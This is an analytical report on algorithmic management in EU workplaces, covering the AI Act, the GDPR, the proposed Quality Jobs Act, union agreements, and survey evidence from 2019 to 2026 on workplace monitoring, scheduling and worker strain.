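Eurofound is particularly worried that providers of recruitment and work management systems assess for themselves whether their products meet the act's requirements. In July 2024 it warned that employees' protection would depend on how accurate and thorough these self-assessments were, and called for robust enforcement by a supervisory authority. This worry seems justified, because a provider has an interest in passing its own product and may not know how each customer will use it. For example, a bank might use a scoring tool to decide who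 needs training, while a call centre uses the same tool to decide whom to dismiss.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the duties for employment systems to December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, an employer installing such a system now has about a year before the duties apply. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, write that the package also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026. That change affects equipment such as forklifts with AI-controlled brakes, but not rota or appraisal software.

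Some older EU laws apply whatever technology an employer uses. The directive on transparent and predictable working conditions lets employees with mostly unpredictable schedules refuse work outside agreed hours or at too short notice, even if a program assigned it. The Occupational Safety and Health Framework Directive requires employers to assess health risks, including psychosocial ones, and to consult workers on new technology that affects health and safety.

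The GDPR also applies to rule-based software, but Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's proposed GDPR amendments would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used one of those rights, access to their own data, to defend their interests against the company.

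### The Quality Jobs Act

In a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on digitalisation, AI and algorithmic management in all workplaces, covering transparency, human oversight, data protection and consultation. Parliament can only request such a proposal. It wants people to make the decisions on renewing or ending contracts and on changing pay, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management* (2026). The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026).

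The European Commission's own plan is the Quality Jobs Act. The Commission consulted unions and employers twice, and 34 European organisations took part in the first round, 22 of them representing employers. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for action. One is algorithmic management and AI, where the Commission aims to make automated decisions more transparent and protect workers from excessive monitoring. The others are health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several separate instruments.

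Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. It had not appeared by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to EFBWW, the federation of building workers' unions. Their main demands concerned subcontracting, labour intermediaries and inspections, so even unions divide their attention between algorithmic management and other issues. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the new date was 15 December and that unions were asking the Commission to rework the text. Parliament and the member states would still have to approve any directive, and national laws would have to follow, so employees would probably wait years for its protection.

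### What unions have negotiated

Collective agreements could fill some of these gaps sooner, but few do. Riso and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 148 trade union representatives in several European countries, about 20% said their agreements contained provisions on AI. Another survey figure is higher, at 42%, but it counts service-sector unions negotiating over AI, and many of those talks may not have produced an agreement. In France, only about 240 of nearly 285,000 company agreements signed between 2017 and 2024 mentioned AI. Among these, agreements in finance and insurance dealt with handing decisions and monitoring to algorithms, and those in manufacturing and transport linked AI to performance tracking.

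Norway's main agreement for 2022–2025, between LO and NHO, recognised the data shop steward, a new role for a union representative who specialises in digital systems. The role builds on the older Norwegian duty to discuss control measures, because representatives can say little about a system they do not understand.

Spain's 2021 banking agreement gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, except where the law allows it. They can also ask for a person to intervene if they dispute an algorithm's result. If a bank uses only digital models to make staffing decisions, it must tell employee representatives what data the algorithms use, how they work and how the bank evaluates the results. These clauses cover much the same ground as Italy's 2023 law and have the same gap, because they do not apply when a bank's managers approve each decision. Spanish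 bank employees can still rely on the Riders' Law in that case.

Several things hold bargaining back. In one survey of union members across Europe, 32% did not know whether their workplace used algorithmic technology or were unaware that it did. Employers often buy finished products that they can't easily alter, and may not understand them much better than their employees do. Consultation is also often weak or absent in retail, transport and warehousing, which are among the sectors that algorithmic management affects most. National institutions also affect bargaining. A comparison of banks in Norway and the United Kingdom found that Norwegian unions had been more successful at negotiating limits on digital monitoring.

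Riso and colleagues also cite evidence that consultation benefits both sides. In an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing, employers who had consulted workers or their representatives about AI were more likely to report good effects on performance and working conditions. Fewer than half had done so. Well-run companies may consult more, so the survey doesn't show that consultation caused the better results. A later OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms is more direct evidence. Workers, managers and works council members agreed on system designs that kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs. But it was a laboratory exercise in a country with strong works councils, so the result may not apply to workplaces such as a warehouse without a union.

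### The dispute over new rules

Unions want binding law. On 28 January 2026, ETUC's executive committee adopted a reply to the Commission's first consultation, calling for EU legislation on algorithmic management (ETUC, 2026). In July, according to a statement published by industriAll Europe, ETUC said that the Commission's second consultation paper raised the right issues but that its non-legislative options would not be enough. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, the federation of service workers' unions, argues in Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that the safeguards in the Platform Work Directive should apply in all sectors. He also says that workers need information before a system is introduced, because they cannot really negotiate without it.

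Aloisi and De Stefano go further than most of these demands. They want collective bargaining to cover the introduction and design of systems, because employees who are told about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. Under their proposals, employers would also have to suspend harmful systems and would remain responsible for software they buy from vendors. De Stefano's earlier work is one of the main sources for the bargaining chapter by Riso and colleagues, so the chapter's similar arguments are not independent of theirs.

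BusinessEurope thinks existing EU law protects employees adequately. According to Riso and colleagues, it warns that more binding rules could stifle innovation and competitiveness, and asks for simpler rules and better implementation. It does support involving employee representatives when employers introduce AI. Pape reports that its response to the Commission's consultation argues more generally that most European jobs are good, and far better than those elsewhere, and that an ageing workforce and a shortage of suitable recruits are larger problems.

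The employers are right that existing law is broader than unions sometimes suggest. The duty to assess psychosocial risks applies to an exhausting work target whether a learning system, a spreadsheet or a supervisor set it. Some researchers think strictly applying the GDPR would also solve many of the problems. But better enforcement would not extend the AI Act to rule-based software or give an Italian employee information about a program that only advises her manager, so the case for new legislation seems stronger on those two points.

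Eurofound's position has varied between publications. Riso's earlier digest recommended that EU rules on AI also apply to algorithm-based systems, which would have brought in the rule-based rota program. The 2025 working paper suggests that the Platform Work Directive's chapter on algorithmic management could serve as a model for rules covering all workers. The October 2026 report is more cautious. In it, Eurofound recommends:

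- transparency about what employers monitor, how they use the data and how they make decisions;
- strong enforcement of labour and data protection law, and of existing rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining;
- impact assessments and employee involvement when employers introduce a system;
- redesigning jobs so that employees have enough support and other resources to meet the demands.

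The 2026 report calls common baseline protections "essential" and says that social dialogue, collective bargaining and practical guidance can help put them into effect. It does not ask for a new directive, and it leaves open whether existing law already provides these protections.

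## How common it is and what it does to work: surveys from 2019 to 2026

### What managers reported in 2019

Eurofound's first EU-wide figures on monitoring come from the 2019 European Company Survey, which it ran with Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. Managers in 21,869 establishments across the EU and the UK filled in an online questionnaire. The survey covered only market-sector establishments with at least 10 employees, so it left out small shops and public administration.

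According to Riso, 51% of EU establishments used data analytics: 24% only to improve processes, 5% only to monitor employees' performance, and 22% for both. In total, 27% used it to monitor employees. Among the establishments using data analytics, 52% had increased their use over the previous three years and 1% had reduced it.

Monitoring was more common in large establishments (40%) than in small ones (25%), and in transport (36%) than in construction (20%). Romania had the highest rate (50%) and Germany the lowest (13%). German works councils can veto some forms of monitoring, which may partly explain the low rate there. But across the EU and the UK, establishments with recognised employee representation were more likely to monitor (34%) than those without (24%). Establishments with representation were also larger, but that explains only some of the gap.

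Establishments that monitored employees scored lower on workplace well-being and higher on business performance, after Eurofound controlled for size, sector and country. Riso calls the link with well-being small. Managers, rather than employees, supplied the answers for both scores. The well-being score reflects managers' relations with employees and their problems with motivation, absence and staff retention. The performance score combines profits, production and expectations about profits and employment. Profitable companies can more easily afford analytics, so the higher score doesn't show that monitoring improves performance. A meta-analysis of 63 studies by Siegel and colleagues (2022), which Riso and colleagues cite, found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance on average, but increased stress and reduced job satisfaction.

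Monitoring had little relationship with the share of employees who organised their own work, although employers might be expected to monitor more where supervisors see less of the work. It was somewhat more strongly related to machine-paced work, perhaps because the machines produce the data. Even where machines or computers set the pace for at least 80% of employees, only 36–39% of establishments used analytics to monitor performance.

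### What employees thought of monitoring

Riso's 2020 report also covers a survey of 6,003 Norwegian employees (Bråten, 2019). Employees who knew their employer used a particular kind of monitoring said how far they agreed with statements about it. The table gives the percentage who agreed fully or partly.

| Statement | Communications | Access control | Cameras | Work or performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
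| Gives the employer too much control over how I work | 29 | 13 | 19 | 27 |
| Gives me less flexibility in my working day | 23 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Is a source of stress | 21 | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| Reduces trust between management and me | 25 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Is necessary for control of time use and productivity | 22 | 22 | 12 | 47 |

Most employees did not agree with the negative statements, although some of these employees may have been neutral. More than a quarter of those with performance monitoring thought it gave the employer too much control. Norway may also be a favourable case, because its main national agreement requires employers to discuss control measures with employee representatives, yet only 40% of employees said such a discussion had taken place, and 45% didn't know.

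In a British survey of 425 people, Furnham and Swami (2015) found that those with more negative views of workplace surveillance reported less autonomy. Surveillance may reduce autonomy, or people with little autonomy may resent surveillance more. Case studies are more useful for understanding how autonomy is lost. At a Spanish wholesaler, managers tracked salespeople through handheld devices and used the recorded hours to pressure them. Monitoring then spread to route planning, which the salespeople had previously done as they saw fit.

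Reducing software monitoring does not always improve job quality. When Gillet and colleagues (2016) reduced it in a French call centre, performance rose slightly, but some aspects of job quality got worse. The researchers attributed this to staff losing the live figures that had given them a sense of control, and to supervisors finding other intrusive ways to watch them.

### What workers reported in 2024

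Interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey 2024 spoke face to face with workers in 35 countries. They asked workers to what extent a computer program allocated their tasks, determined when they had to work, and monitored their performance. The four answers ranged from "to a large extent" to "not at all".

In Eurofound's October 2026 report, 19% of employees in the EU said a program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines their working hours.

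Earlier releases gave lower figures. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, a presentation of the first findings, put monitoring at 17%, task allocation at 16% and scheduling also at 10%. Those were percentages of all workers, including the self-employed, who are seldom monitored by an employer's software. For example, if 14% of workers were self-employed and 5% of them reported monitoring, a rate of 19% among the rest would give 17% overall. Riso and colleagues give 18% for all workers, perhaps because they used a different version of the data.

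According to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), the earlier figures count people who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". The October figures probably count the same answers, since they differ from the earlier ones by about as much as you would expect from leaving out the self-employed.

The three percentages can't be added because one employee may report two or three functions. In the first findings, 26% of respondents said a program decided some elements of their work. Only 15% of all respondents, a little over half of that group, said there was a clear procedure for disputing an automated decision.

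Financial services is the most affected sector, with 35% of workers reporting monitoring and 34% reporting task allocation. In transport, 31% report monitoring, 25% task allocation and 18% scheduling, the highest scheduling figure of any sector. The October report also finds high figures in information and communications, and finds all three functions uncommon in education, construction, agriculture and mining. Clerical workers, technicians, and plant and machine operators report the most algorithmic management. Scheduling varies less by occupation than monitoring and task allocation do.

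Riso and colleagues suggest that regulation may explain some of this, since banks must prevent insider trading and transport companies must follow safety rules. If so, some monitoring in these sectors would continue even if employers saw no commercial benefit in it.

Eurofound's tone has changed more than its figures. In the first findings it called the three practices "not that widespread", while the October report describes algorithmic management as "an important feature of workplace digitalisation". Both descriptions seem fair when the practice affects about one employee in five overall and one worker in three in finance. Online platform workers report much more of it. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of those surveyed reported constant time tracking, two-thirds monitoring of their communications and half surveillance of their screens. Eurofound's *Platform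 work* gives the sample size as 3,830.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Between 2021 and 2025, several other organisations tried to measure algorithmic management. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran AIM-WORK, and the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, ran the OSH Pulse survey of workers and the ESENER survey of establishments. The Commission also paid for a Eurobarometer opinion poll, and the OECD surveyed managers. The table draws on the comparison by Riso and colleagues.

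| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | 70,316 workers | An automatic system does it with little or no human input | 24% hours or shifts, 21% tasks |
| OSH Pulse, 2025 | 28,220 workers | The organisation uses digital technology for it | 27% tasks or shifts, 25% monitoring |
| Eurobarometer, 2024 | 26,415 members of the public | Digital technology, including AI, does it often or always, in a current or past workplace | 29% schedules, 24% monitoring |
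| ESENER, 2024 | Over 41,000 establishments | The establishment uses machines or computers for it | 9% tasks or shifts, 7% monitoring |
| OECD, 2024 | Managers in firms with 20 or more employees | The firm has at least one of many listed tools | 79% in four EU countries |

In AIM-WORK, 24% of workers said yes to the question on scheduling, while the comparable figure in Eurofound's survey was 10%. This is puzzling because AIM-WORK's question is stricter, covering only scheduling with little or no human input. One reason may be that AIM-WORK used a yes-or-no question, so people who would have answered "to a small extent" in Eurofound's survey could say yes. The question also mentions a tablet, smartphone or app, so a nurse who reads her rota on her phone might say yes even if the ward manager wrote it.

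The highest figure for workers comes from FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. It found that 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experience at least one form of algorithmic management. These sectors are likely to use it heavily, so the figure can't be applied to Nordic workers in general, let alone to the EU.

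Riso and colleagues conclude that algorithmic management affects about a quarter to a third of European workers. This is a reasonable rough range for people who experience at least one form of it, but none of the three practices in Eurofound's survey reaches a quarter by itself. The October 2026 figures are better for estimating how common a particular practice is among employees, because they come from a large face-to-face survey in which employees answered questions about their own jobs.

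### Why 2019 and 2024 do not form a trend

Eurofound's earlier figure for monitoring, 27%, is a share of workplaces, and its later figure, 19%, is a share of employees, so the two don't show that monitoring has fallen. Large workplaces monitor more, which would make the share of employees higher than the share of workplaces. But a company that monitors its call centre may not monitor its accountants, which would make the share of employees lower.

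The country results don't match either. Romania and Croatia ranked highest in 2019, while Riso and colleagues report that most of the practices in the 2024 survey were more common in the Benelux countries, Ireland and some Nordic countries. Attitudes to monitoring could hardly have changed that much in five years, so the two surveys probably measured different things.

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different dates. In a French Labour Ministry survey that Riso cites, the share of employees reporting monitoring by computer systems rose by 18 percentage points between 1994 and 2017, to almost a third. The OSH Pulse figure for automatic allocation of tasks or shifts fell from 30% in 2022 to 27% in 2025, but EU-OSHA had added online interviews to the telephone ones, which may have affected the answers. According to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*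 page, that edition had new questions on digitalisation. If Eurofound repeats them in the next edition, it will be able to measure a trend too.

### Demands, resources and strain

In the October 2026 report, employees under algorithmic management report higher demands of almost every kind, including physical risks and job insecurity. The largest differences are in quantitative demands (the amount and pace of work), time-related demands and emotional demands. These employees are also more likely to say that performance targets or machines determine how quickly they work.

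Results for job resources, which include autonomy, are more mixed. Task allocation by software is associated with new tasks, the removal of old ones and more contact with colleagues, so some employees may gain variety or support. Performance monitoring is linked to fewer resources. In a preliminary analysis of the same survey, Riso and colleagues found that employees whose performance or hours a program controlled had less say over when they took breaks.

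Employees subject to algorithmic management report more job strain. The link is strongest for scheduling and monitoring and weakest for task allocation. Of the three, monitoring is most consistently associated with poorer health and well-being.

Eurofound also examines whether algorithmic management worsens the effects of strain. Monitoring worsens them slightly. Employees who experience both strain and monitoring report more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. Task allocation makes no difference to the effects of strain, and scheduling seems to ease them slightly.

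A simple formula can illustrate this, although Eurofound's own analysis is more detailed and sorts jobs into a range of profiles from highly strained to highly resourced:

exhaustion = a + b × strain + c × monitoring + d × (strain × monitoring)

Strain is 1 for an employee in a strained job and 0 for anyone else, and monitoring is coded the same way, so the last term affects the score only when an employee has both. Suppose exhaustion runs from 0 to 100, with a = 30, b = 20 and c = 3. An employee with neither scores 30, one with monitoring alone scores 33, and one with strain alone scores 50. An employee with both would score 53 if the two effects simply added up, but scores 55 if d is 2. Eurofound is describing this extra increase when it says that monitoring compounds strain.

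The next table uses the same invented numbers for all three functions and changes only d.

| Function | d | Exhaustion in a strained job with this function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance monitoring | +2 | 55 |
| Task allocation | 0 | 53 |
| Scheduling | −1 | 52 |

In this example, the employee with automated scheduling is still worse off than a strained employee without it, who scores 50. The easing means only that the two factors together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Eurofound also calls this result marginally significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The value of d reflects only how strain affects people, and does not capture that employees with automated scheduling are more likely to be in a strained job.

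### Why the links may not be causal

Each worker answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether the software or the strain came first. Monitoring may make people work faster, but employers may also prefer to install it where work is already fast and there are targets to check, as in a call centre. Exhausted employees may also be more likely to notice monitoring or to report it. Comparing workers in similar sectors and occupations reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, since two clerical jobs in the same industry can be very different.

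The compounding result may also reflect differences in the kind of monitoring, which could mean a monthly count of completed files or a record of every pause between calls. If employers use the harsher kind more often in strained jobs, monitoring would appear to make strain worse even if each kind affected everyone equally.

Other research makes a causal effect more plausible. Riso and colleagues describe several ways in which algorithmic management could change a job:

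- **Detailed instructions.** A handheld scanner that tells a warehouse worker what to pick next takes over decisions about the order of the work, so she has less autonomy and uses fewer skills.
- **Continuous measurement.** Amazon's warehouses record "time off task", and workers who miss their target rate risk dismissal.
- **Narrow measures.** In a large Irish shop, Evans and Kitchin (2018) found that staff worked "for the data", while the help they gave customers went unrecorded.
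- **Schedules that follow demand.** Software that adjusts shifts to expected customer numbers can leave employees with unstable hours. Shop workers in Sweden described having to "chase hours".

Much of this evidence comes from case studies in warehouses, shops and call centres, and Amazon appears often. The AIM-WORK survey, which covers the whole EU workforce, finds only mild negative correlations between algorithmic management and autonomy. The effects can also be good. In French emergency departments, systems that predicted surges in patient numbers helped organise the workload and reduce stress.

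### What makes the effects better or worse

The effect of monitoring on workers seems to depend on its purpose and on the rest of the job. Holman and colleagues (2002) surveyed 347 customer service agents in two British call centres and found that intensive monitoring strongly predicted strain. Agents were less exhausted and depressed when the monitoring was meant to develop their skills. The link between intensive monitoring and strain was also weaker for agents with more control over their work and more support from supervisors. This fits well with Eurofound's 2026 finding that monitoring does more harm in jobs where demands exceed resources.

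Researchers have studied employee involvement more than any other factor. EU-OSHA compared two car industry companies that used algorithms for similar purposes. The Italian company explained its systems and involved its workers, who had more autonomy and better health and safety. The Belgian company did neither, and its workers had intense, stressful jobs. But it also had high staff turnover and many temporary contracts, which could have caused some of the stress on their own.

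The Nordic union survey gives a better idea of how much difference involvement can make. The table shows some of its regression estimates, as reproduced by Riso and colleagues. A negative estimate means that algorithmic management is associated with less of an outcome, and a positive estimate means it is associated with more.

| Workplace | Autonomy | Workload | Stress | Job insecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
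| Employees have little influence | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Employees have much influence | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Little transparency | −0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Much transparency | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The loss of autonomy disappears where employees have influence over decisions. Riso and colleagues are right that participation does not offset the additional workload and stress, but the estimates for both fall by about half when employees have more influence. Transparency does less than participation to reduce stress. Neither seems to help with job insecurity, perhaps because employees who understand a system and even had a say in its design can still lose their jobs because of the figures it produces.
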